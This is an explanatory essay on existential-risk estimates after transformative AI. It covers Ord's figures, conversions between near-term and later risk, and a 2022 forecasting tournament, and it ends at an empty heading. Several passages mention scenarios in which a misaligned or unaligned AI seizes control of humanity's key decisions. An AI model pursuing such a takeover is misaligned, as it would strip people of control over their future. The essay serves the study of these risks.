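# Estimates of existential risk after transformative AI arrives

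## Near-term risk, later risk and how to compare them

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. An asteroid or a supervolcano could cause one, but people who study the subject worry far more about technology, especially engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have tried to estimate the probability of such an event, usually for the present century. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% total risk for the century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

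An estimate of existential risk this century doesn't cover the risk afterward. Two people can both put the risk at 20% by 2100, while one expects survivors to be safe for good and the other expects every later century to be just as dangerous. Fewer people have estimated the risk after 2100, and their estimates cover different periods and often different events, so comparing them requires defining terms and doing a little arithmetic.

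### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction, the simpler idea, means the end of the human species. Some studies also count a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) takes this threshold from a forecasting tournament.

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Bostrom divides it into four classes based on "technological maturity", which is close to the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before reaching maturity, or survive without ever reaching it, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a dismal form that can't be fixed. Or it may reach maturity in good shape but lose its prospects later, which he calls subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks subsequent ruination is probably unlikely, because settlements on many worlds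 would survive a disaster on one of them, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and a mature civilization would have superintelligent advice. This is an early argument that later risk is low, but it covers only the period after technological maturity, which could come long after the first AI that transforms the economy.

The choice of definition matters more over long periods. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will certainly go extinct eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. On her account, it would also not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolved into a different species with the same capacity for thought and feeling. That could plausibly happen by the year 3000, and it would be extinction under a definition that counts only *Homo sapiens*. A permanent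 worldwide dictatorship, by contrast, might kill few people and still count as an existential catastrophe.

The date of a catastrophe can also depend on how catastrophe is defined. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model futures in which a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human flourishing, takes control of the main decisions in the world. Extinction may follow at once, or it may come much later, because the AI gains a new capability or through an accident whose probability had been growing unnoticed. If an irreversible takeover happened in 2060 and the last people died in 2300, this would count as a near-term event in estimates of existential catastrophe but a later one in estimates of extinction.

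Transformative AI also needs a definition, because some estimates start from its arrival. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version gives several ways to qualify. AI systems might be able to do, unaided, all the scientific work behind a technology that drives such a transition, or to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 at a cost similar to that of hiring people. An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might also be the main driver itself. Growiec and Prettner require AI to outperform people at every task with economic value, which Karnofsky does not, so their transformative AI could arrive years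 later than his. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reported that most people who came across Karnofsky's short definition misunderstood it.

### Three clocks

Forecasters estimate existential risk over three different kinds of period. Some estimates run to a fixed date, such as 2100, some are measured in years from the arrival of transformative AI, and some cover the whole future.

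Near-term risk is the chance of catastrophe by a stated date this century, usually 2100, and later risk is the chance that the catastrophe comes after that date. For most forecasters, the near-term period includes decades after transformative AI arrives, so the two terms don't mean risk before and after AI. Growiec and Prettner list expected arrival dates from 2027 to 2047, the latter from a survey of AI researchers, which leaves 53 to 73 years between arrival and 2100. The median on the prediction site Metaculus was 2032 as of April 2026. With arrival dates like these, an estimate of risk by 2100 is mostly an estimate of risk after transformative AI, and later risk is the risk that remains after the world has lived with the technology for about two generations.

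A forecaster's estimate of the risk before 2100 depends on when she expects transformative AI to arrive, as well as on how dangerous she thinks it is. Suppose she thinks it brings a 10% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over its first ten years, and no danger after that. If she is sure it will arrive in 2045, she puts the risk before 2100 at 10% and the later risk at zero. If she is sure it will arrive in 2095, she puts the risk at 5% before 2100 and 5% after. In general, she would calculate her risk by 2100 by multiplying the probability of each possible arrival year *a* by D(2100 − *a*), where D(*s*) is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within *s* years of arriving, and adding up the results. The popular term "p(doom)" leaves this step implicit. According to Growiec and Prettner, it typically refers to extinction within the twenty-first century, while "p(doom|TAI)" refers to extinction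 following the arrival of transformative AI. Converting one into the other requires a view on when transformative AI will arrive.

Estimates that cover all future time raise a different problem. Taken literally, the chance that humanity *ever* goes extinct is 100%, so an all-time estimate is informative only if the forecaster excludes a natural end in the far future, as Bostrom and Greaves both do. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity realizes a good part of its potential and then ends with the heat death of the universe.

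### Converting one figure into another

Let C(t) be the chance that a catastrophe has happened by time t. For a date T, such as 2100, and any later time t, the later risk is simply

C(t) − C(T).

This number has an awkward property: it shrinks when near-term risk is very high, because few futures are left in which anything can go wrong later. To ask how dangerous the world would be for people who reach 2100, one has to divide by the chance of reaching it:

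later risk given survival = (C(t) − C(T)) / (1 − C(T)).

A hypothetical forecaster puts existential risk at 20% by 2100 and 30% for all time, so her later risk is 10%. She gives an 80% chance of reaching 2100 safely, which makes her later risk given survival 10/80, or 12.5%. A third of her total risk (10 of 30 percentage points) falls after 2100, the date at which most estimates stop. The table compares her with two other hypothetical forecasters.

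| Risk by 2100 | Risk for all time | Later risk | Later risk given survival | Share of all risk after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 80% |

The forecaster who puts the risk before 2100 at 90% and the one who puts it at 1% give nearly the same risk after 2100, 5% and 4%. But the first thinks that if humanity survives this century, it has only an even chance of avoiding a later catastrophe. The second thinks that chance is 96%, even though four fifths of the total risk in that forecast falls after 2100.

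The subtraction works only if both figures concern the same event. Subtracting the probability of extinction by 2100 from the probability of existential catastrophe over all time doesn't give the risk after 2100, because part of the difference comes from the wider definition of existential catastrophe. Both figures must also come from the same person. In a survey, the respondent with the median estimate for 2100 may not be the one with the median estimate for a later date, so subtracting medians gives a rough guide at best.

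Periods of different length need one more conversion, to risk per year. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, supplies it. If the danger is constant at a rate h, the chance of surviving n years is exp(−hn). Setting this equal to 1 − q, where q is the total risk over the period, and solving for h gives

average annual risk = −ln(1 − q) / n.

Strictly speaking, h is a rate, not a probability, a distinction that *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) draws in a study of falls. The exact chance of catastrophe in one year is 1 − exp(−h), which is almost identical to h when the risk is small. The two differ noticeably only in extreme cases. For example, a 90% risk over ten years means a rate of 0.23 a year and a yearly probability of about 21%.

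An annual risk figure depends on when the forecaster thinks the dangerous period starts. For the invented forecaster, 20% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 comes to 0.30% a year. If she thinks all of the danger begins with transformative AI in 2045, the same 20% is spread over 55 years and comes to 0.41% a year. Clancy has to choose a starting year explicitly, because he assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction. He picks a year in which the ability appears and spreads the tournament's forecasts for such a pandemic over the years from then to 2100. For the tournament's domain experts, the specialists whom the organizers recruited, he gets a little over 0.02% a year.

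Her 12.5% after 2100 is harder to convert to an annual rate because it has no end date. Spread over a thousand years, it is about 0.013% a year, less than a twentieth of the rate before 2100. Over ten thousand years, it is about 0.0013% a year. If the future has no end, any all-time risk below 100% requires the average annual risk to fall toward zero. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−H), where H is the sum of all the annual rates. For an all-time risk of 30%, H is 0.36, and an endless series of annual rates can add up to 0.36 only if nearly all of them are close to zero.

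Toby Ord, the philosopher whose estimate of one in six for this century is probably the best known, makes the same point with round numbers in *The Precipice*. Aird (2020) quotes the passage in *What is existential security?*. At a steady 1% risk per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk started at 1% and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%. Ord calls this condition existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Aird adds that a constant risk would also qualify if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over the trillion years that the stars might last.

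So a person who puts the all-time risk at 30% has, perhaps without noticing, predicted that those who survive will have many centuries of very low existential risk. She need not expect anyone to *make* the world safer, because she may only be unsure how dangerous it already is. Suppose she gives even odds to two possibilities: that every century carries a 40% risk, or that no century carries any. Her estimate for this century is 20%. Survival would be evidence for the safe world and would lower her credence in the dangerous one from 50% to 37.5%, so her estimate for the next century would be 15%. Her estimate would keep falling with each century survived, even though the danger is constant in both worlds.

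### Why philosophers ask

Philosophers care how existential risk changes over time because this affects how much good it does to reduce the risk. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that higher risk this century makes reducing it more valuable only if risk later falls.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The expected value of the future is then

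v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the expected value of the future becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r. Subtracting the old value from the new one leaves

v · fr/r = fv.

The gain from halving this century's risk does not depend on r. Halving a risk of 20% raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth v/r, or the value of five centuries. Halving a risk of 2% raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth fifty centuries. The gain in both cases is half the value of a century. A higher risk means there is more to prevent this century, but it also makes survival worth less because the same risk returns in every later century.

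The result changes if risk later falls. Thorstad uses "time of perils", after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk falls to a low level s right after this century, surviving the century is worth v/s instead of v/r. The same action is then worth fr · v/s, which grows with r, so high near-term risk adds urgency only for someone who also expects low later risk. With a risk of 20% now and 0.1% per century afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth twenty centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model.

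Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. He considers growing wisdom, growing wealth and space settlement as reasons it might, and finds none convincing. He leaves aside whether advanced AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the remaining dangers.

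## Toby Ord's estimates for this century and for the whole future

Toby Ord has published one estimate of existential risk for the coming century and another for the whole future, so the risk he assigns to later centuries can be found by subtraction. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. His best guess for the twentieth century is one in a hundred. He calls the period that began with the first atomic bomb "the Precipice", and he thinks it will probably end within a few centuries, either in catastrophe or in lasting safety.

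Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, but readers often take it as the chance of extinction alone. Stern (2023) does so in the headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

### The table of risks

Ord breaks the total down by cause, for roughly the hundred years to 2120.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
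|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
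| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The rows add up to 19%, and AI accounts for more than half of that total. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one existential catastrophe is just under 18%, close to one in six.

Natural causes contribute little to existential risk, and that should hold for later centuries too. Ord explained why in a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). Humanity has survived for about 2,000 centuries. At a natural risk of 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. He thinks it can't be much above one in 10,000 per century. Any large risk after 2120 would therefore have to come from what people do or build.

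He also told Wiblin and colleagues that his one in six estimate includes the effect of people responding to the risks. He expects the world to take them more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses frighten people, and he thinks this will remove about half the danger. If people carry on as they are, he puts the risk at about one in three. The one in six is therefore optimistic in one respect, and someone who expects no such response should start from one in three.

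Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later. For an asteroid, that moment might be the last day anyone could have launched a mission to deflect it. His estimate of the risk after 2120 therefore leaves out the delayed effects of catastrophes that became irreversible before then.

The table also covers twenty years beyond the usual cut-off of 2100. If the risk were spread evenly, one in six over a hundred years would be 0.18% a year, or a little under 14% by 2100. But Ord doesn't expect an even spread, because he thinks neither AI nor engineered pandemics could realistically have caused a catastrophe within a year of 2020. His implied figure for 2100 is probably somewhat lower than 14%.

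### How he gets one in ten for AI

Ord calculates his AI estimate from two probabilities. He gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that humanity stays in charge of its future through the transition. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his estimate of one in ten.

He takes the 50% partly from his own knowledge of the field (his first degree was in computer science) and partly from surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave answers around that level. For the 20%, he argues that humans control the fate of chimpanzees and most other species because of their mental abilities, and that they would be building something that takes this advantage away. Researchers working on giving such a system the right goals find the problem very hard and aren't especially hopeful. Being 95%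 confident that it will go well would require knowing a good deal about a machine that nobody had yet designed.

This supports a figure that isn't tiny, but not 20% specifically, as Ord acknowledges. He wouldn't find a 2% estimate of the risk from AI very different from his own 10%, because it takes little evidence to move an estimate by a factor of five on a question this uncertain. He also doesn't claim that AI would kill everyone. A badly aligned system might keep people alive because they are the most interesting thing within its reach, but humanity would still have lost its future. His 10% includes such outcomes, so it can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk.

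Ord's 50% leaves an even chance that nobody builds such a system by 2120. If somebody eventually builds one after that, and the danger is still 20%, this adds roughly another ten percentage points of risk after 2120. Ord gives both numbers but doesn't make this calculation. The danger may well fall below 20% by then, since people would have longer to work on the problem.

### One in two for the whole future

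In *The Precipice*, Ord also estimates that humanity has about a one in two chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe and reaching something close to the best future available to it. This estimate has no end date and is recorded in Aird's (2020) database of published estimates.

If the other half of the probability is all catastrophe, the risk after this century is 1/2 − 1/6, or one in three. Dividing by the 5/6 chance of getting through the century gives the later risk given survival:

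(1/2 − 1/6) / (5/6) = 2/5, or 40%.

A third of the total risk in Ord's forecast falls in this century and two thirds falls afterward, so quoting only his one in six estimate for this century leaves out most of the risk.

Strictly, 40% is an upper limit. Ord's one in two is the chance that humanity both avoids catastrophe and fulfils its potential, and some futures might achieve only the first. If such futures make up 5 of the 50 percentage points of failure, the later risk given survival is 34%. Their share would be smaller if permanently falling far short of humanity's potential itself counts as a catastrophe, as it generally would under Bostrom's definition.

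### Whether this fits a short period of danger

Ord expects the 40% risk, which has no end date, to come from severe danger over a short time rather than slight danger over a very long one. He argues that humanity can't survive many centuries at a risk of one in six per century, so the Precipice is unlikely to last more than a few centuries. If the risk stayed at one in six, the chance of surviving would be 48% over four centuries, 16% over ten, and below 3% over twenty.

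The first of these numbers is almost exactly Ord's chance of success over all time. A one in two chance corresponds to about 3.8 centuries at the present level of risk, counting this one, followed by no risk at all. That agrees well with his "handful of centuries".

Other paths lead to the same total. Ord warns that the risk will rise if power keeps outgrowing wisdom. If it doubled to one in three in the next century, that would leave 10% for all the time after that. Or it might fall by about a quarter each century and still be just above 1% in the tenth. But the risk can't stay moderate indefinitely, because even 1% per century, starting in the next one, would use up the remaining 40% in about 5,000 years. Ord thinks the Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

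The two claims are consistent. Ord expects most of the danger after this century to come in the next few centuries, and he thinks that if humanity survives this century, it has about a 60% chance of reaching a state in which existential risk is almost nil.

In the book's first chapter, Ord writes that humanity is "likely to make it through this period", which sounds more hopeful than one in two. The two statements agree only if "likely" means a bit more than even odds and something can still go wrong afterward. In an interview with Fitch, Ord said a "Long Reflection" should follow the Precipice. During this period, which might last centuries, people would decide how to govern many planets and whether to alter human nature. He said they could squander some of humanity's potential if they got the answers wrong. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a 60% chance of getting through the Precipice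 and a five in six chance of choosing well afterward would give one in two.

### Why he expects the danger to end

Ord's hope for the later centuries rests mainly on moral and political change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the case for protecting humanity's future is clear and strong but has received little attention. Concern for animals and the environment went from marginal to central in ordinary morality within a few decades, and he thinks concern for future generations could do the same. The world is also better able to act on that concern than it was five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic and nobody could have set up a global institution.

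Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, thought Ord's examples pointed the other way. Many people accept the strong arguments against factory farming and climate change, yet both problems have grown. Ord answered that Britain had raised its standards for farmed animals and almost stopped burning coal, but he granted that a moral view can become widespread without determining government policy. He also sees why governments would spend too little on reducing global risks. Britain has about 1% of the world's people, so it would bear the full cost of reducing such a risk but receive about a hundredth of the benefit, even before counting future generations. Ord is defending the "growing wisdom" that Thorstad considered and found unconvincing, and his defence better supports the claim that security is possible than the claim that it is probable. A 60% chance seems to fairly reflect the view of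 someone who accepts the argument but recognises the objections.

Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is another reason for caution about later centuries. He set it as high as one in 30 because people fifty or a hundred years ago would have struggled to name the dangers that now worry him most. Science will presumably keep producing surprises. Koehler suggested that over a million years, rather than a hundred, the unknown risks would probably be the largest. Ord thought that could be right, but he hoped a more careful civilization would start to reduce every kind of risk, including those it couldn't yet name.

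Ord also has a more abstract reason to expect danger early. The philosopher Will MacAskill had argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the starting probability that this century is the most important should be very small. Ord replied that extinction can happen only once, so an early extinction rules out a later one, and the probability should start high and fall. If the risk per period is constant but unknown, each period that passes safely is evidence that it is low. About 5% of the people who have ever lived are alive now, and Ord applied his reasoning to the number of people to get a starting probability of roughly one in 20. He admitted that the same reasoning, applied backward in time, makes it almost certain that the most important time is already past, which he doesn't believe.

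This argument can't support his estimate of one in two for the whole future, and he doesn't use it that way. In its standard form, Laplace's law of succession, the chance of surviving *n* periods is 1/(*n* + 1), so the risk in each period keeps shrinking but the chance of lasting forever is zero. For an even chance of permanent success, some worlds have to be genuinely safe, or people have to make them safe.

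### How precise the numbers are

Ord warns readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and in the table's caption he says each could easily be three times higher or lower.

Michael Aird doubts even the factor of three. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), he argues that it may be reasonable to remain unsure of the order of magnitude on a subject like this, even after a decade of research. The uncertainty is also lopsided, because a risk of one in ten could be a hundred times lower but not a hundred times higher. A commenter defended the factor of three as rounding, since if Ord picked the nearest power of ten, he could be off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.2. This explanation fits the entries that are powers of ten, but not one in 30 or one in 50, which are among the largest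 in the table. It also explains only what Ord's statement means, not whether it is justified, and his remark that 2% for AI would be "not all that different" from 10% already goes beyond a factor of three.

Aird also complains that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only systems that pursue goals their makers never wanted, or it might also include obedient systems that make a disastrous mistake or serve a dictator. It could also include systems that follow what people believe they value but miss what they really value, and systems that cause trouble indirectly, for example by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. Ord concentrates on an AI that seizes control, but also mentions a slow handover of power and deliberate misuse. If his one in ten estimate leaves these out and no other row covers them, his total is too low. The slow handover matters most for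 the split between near-term and later risk, because it may have no clear point of no return, and two people could place the same handover on different sides of 2120.

Other critics think the numbers are far too high. Aird records that James Fodor, responding directly to the table, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Fodor considered only one route to an AI catastrophe and asked readers not to take his estimates very seriously. His figure for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, and his figure for pandemics is more than 16,000 times lower. Replacing Ord's two figures with Fodor's lowers the table's total to about one in 18.

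Ord's estimates of a one in six risk this century and a one in two chance of success over all time imply a later risk of 40%, given survival. If the chance of success stays the same, cutting this century's risk to a third of his estimate, or one in 18, raises the later risk only to 47%. Tripling this century's risk to one in two would leave no later risk. In practice, anyone who changed the estimate for this century that much would also have to reconsider the chance of success over all time, which is a reason to treat the 40% as a reading of Ord's views in 2020 and not as a measurement.

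### What has changed since the book

Both figures come from a text that Ord finished about a year before it was published in March 2020. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a lecture he gave almost four years after publication, he reviewed how four of the risks had changed. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen, because the world was no longer heading for the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and work on reducing nuclear risk had lost a foundation that supplied about 45% of its funding.

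He saw both good and bad developments on pandemics. COVID-19 had exposed weak institutions and led to disappointing spending on future defences, and language models might help people make biological weapons. But companies had also produced several vaccines within a year, and better air filtration and genetic sequencing of samples could protect against new pathogens.

Ord said that when he wrote the book, the leading AI systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. By the time of the lecture, they were language models, which were trained on text containing a vast amount of moral judgment and weren't inherently agents, although he expected people to turn them into agents. He said the scenario at the centre of his AI chapter no longer applied directly. But he also said the race to build advanced AI had spread from a few cautious laboratories to some of the largest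 companies in the world.

These changes affect Ord's one in ten in different ways, but they needn't affect his one in two. His 50% chance that AI surpasses humanity this century now looks low, because the arrival dates that Growiec and Prettner collected are all well before 2100. Raising it to 95% and keeping everything else in the table the same would put the risk from AI at 19% and the total risk for the century at about 26%. Most of the increase would be risk that Ord had assigned to later centuries, so the chance of success over all time could stay at one in two. In that case, the later risk given survival would fall from 40% to about 32%.

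## A 2022 tournament that asked for the year of human extinction

Ord's figures are one philosopher's judgment. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to compare them with the views of many specialists and skilled forecasters. Karger says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that they found no systematic survey. So their research group, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and the year in which they expected humanity to go extinct. Together, the two answers imply a view of how the danger changes after this century.

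### Who took part

The 169 forecasters were either superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, or experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate or existential risk in general. In a summary written with the institute, Bridget Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's companion summary of the AI results reverses these figures, but Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. tastylive's *Fight Club*, an article on the results, also quotes the tournament report as counting 80 specialists.

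About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. According to a passage of the report quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement, which may have raised the experts' estimates. But Karger recalled three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so the superforecasters who joined may have been more worried than their peers.

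The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first gave their estimates privately, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. In the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Forecasters also explained their reasoning in writing, and the organizers paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

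Few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropout matters more for measuring persuasion than for the final estimates, since the people who stayed hardly changed their estimates.

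### Paying people to predict each other

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the institute set money aside to reward accuracy later. It couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed for questions nobody can check. An organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into independent groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives two reasons for using the method on this subject: feedback about accuracy comes slowly, and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

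Rewarding people for matching each other's forecasts doesn't obviously encourage careful ones. Suppose three people estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because nobody gains by changing only their own answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others have to do it too in order to match that person's answer.

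The argument also assumes that people who do the work will reach the same answer. On AI they plainly didn't.

The 2021 paper puts the incentive in a formula. A forecaster who reports f gets

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts and C(e) is the cost of her effort. The weight α measures how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. Her best report is an average of what she believes and what she expects others to say, weighted by α and π. If everyone's information is unbiased, the two coincide and she reports her honest view. If she believes 1%, expects the others to say 5%, and the prize counts three times as much as the truth, she should report 4%.

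A forecaster who knows something the others don't has the same problem, since using it moves her forecast away from theirs. Karger and Monrad propose large teams as a remedy. If each of fifty people has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but not with a sound judgment that most of the group doesn't share.

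The method did well in a trial on short-run questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes awarded by lottery. The median standardized error, where lower is better, was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. So paying for agreement worked about as well as paying for accuracy, and better than paying for neither, although accuracy prizes did slightly better when the researchers scored each person's full range of estimates. The questions resolved within four weeks, and the panel had a record of getting such questions right, whereas nobody has a comparable record on extinction.

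Each forecaster in the tournament stated their own beliefs and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions of the groups' answers earned money. The institute mostly reports the unpaid beliefs, so the pressure to conform that the formula describes didn't directly affect those figures.

People who predicted others well gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts, but 0.24% among the fifth who predicted others best (only five people). Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about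 AI overestimated how worried others were, though their own estimates of the danger could still be right.

### The forecasts for this century

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists, and extinction in those figures includes a fall in population below 5,000.

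| Extinction caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The groups differ about when the risk is greatest as well as how large it is. The AI experts' forecasts work out to an annual risk of 0.054% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.039% from 2051 to 2100, so they expect the risk to peak before mid-century. The superforecasters' annual risk rises almost fivefold between the same two periods, from 0.0015% to 0.007%, and is apparently still growing when their forecasts end in 2100.

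The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk, so short-run accuracy can't settle which group to believe about extinction.

### The year of extinction

The tournament's other questions about risk covered the period up to 2100, but the question about the year of human extinction had no end date. Forecasters also estimated how many people would be born from 2023 onward. The institute asked both questions to a sample of the public, mostly college graduates in Britain and the United States.

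| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Median year of extinction | 90% range for the year | Future births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 6261 | 2080 to 4,750,000 | 135 billion |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 15,000 | 2250 to 1,640,000 | 500 billion |
| Public | 5% | 2500 | – | 9 billion |

The ranges for future births are just as wide, from 6.19 billion to 170 trillion for the experts and from 11.7 billion to 100 trillion for the superforecasters.

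A forecaster's median year is the date by which she thinks extinction is as likely as not. Taking the experts' two medians as one person's view, humanity has a 94% chance of reaching 2100 and a 50% chance of reaching 6261. The average annual risk is then 0.079% before 2100, counting from the start of 2023, and

ln(0.94/0.50) / 4,161 = 0.015%

after it. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives 0.013% before 2100 and 0.005% after. The experts' rate falls by a factor of five and the superforecasters' by a factor of about two and a half. Had the risk stayed at its level before 2100, the median years would have been roughly 2900 and 7400.

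The experts, who are the more worried group, therefore expect the steeper fall in risk. But neither group expects the risk to fall to anything near a safe level before its median year for extinction. The experts' later rate is 1.5% per century and the superforecasters' is 0.5%, and even the lower rate is about fifty times Ord's ceiling for natural risk.

The public's answers imply the opposite trend, with annual risk rising from 0.07% before 2100 to 0.16% after, but they deserve little weight. Williams points out that even with a worldwide fertility rate of 1.2 children per woman, far below today's, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200, so the public's answer of 9 billion births is inconsistent with its answer of extinction in 2500. One reader suggested that people had pictured a particular disaster and written down its date. The 5% also comes from the survey Karger described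 to Rodriguez and Harris, in which asking the question differently changed the answers enormously.

### What the ranges add

The ranges show how the forecasters spread the risk over time, which the median year alone does not. The ends of each range appear to be the medians of the forecasters' own 5th and 95th percentiles, which is how Williams describes the range on a similar question. If so, the typical superforecaster sees a 5% chance of extinction by 2250 and a 95% chance by the year 1,640,000. The typical expert sees a 5% chance by 2080, which agrees well with the experts' forecast of 6% by 2100.

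| Group | Period | Average annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2023 to 2100 | 0.079% |
| Experts | 2101 to 6261 | 0.015% |
| Experts | 6262 to 4,750,000 | 0.00005% |
| Superforecasters | 2023 to 2100 | 0.013% |
| Superforecasters | 2101 to 2250 | 0.027% |
| Superforecasters | 2251 to 15,000 | 0.005% |
| Superforecasters | 15,001 to 1,640,000 | 0.00014% |

The superforecasters' answers imply that the annual risk doubles after 2100 before it falls, so they may expect the worst period to come in the next century or the one after. But this inference rests on a small discrepancy. A constant annual risk that reached a total of 5% by 2250 would have reached 1.7% by 2100, and people who answer 1% to one question and imply 1.7% in another may just be answering imprecisely.

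Past the median year, both groups' annual risk drops to roughly Ord's ceiling for natural causes, 0.0001% a year. This suggests that both groups see some prospect of lasting security. The typical expert gives about even odds that humanity ends within some 4,000 years, and puts nearly all her remaining probability on futures that last vastly longer. That is close to Ord's one in two, although his figure excludes a natural end and theirs doesn't. Part of the decline in annual risk may only reflect uncertainty about how dangerous the world already is.

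### AI risk in the twenty-second century

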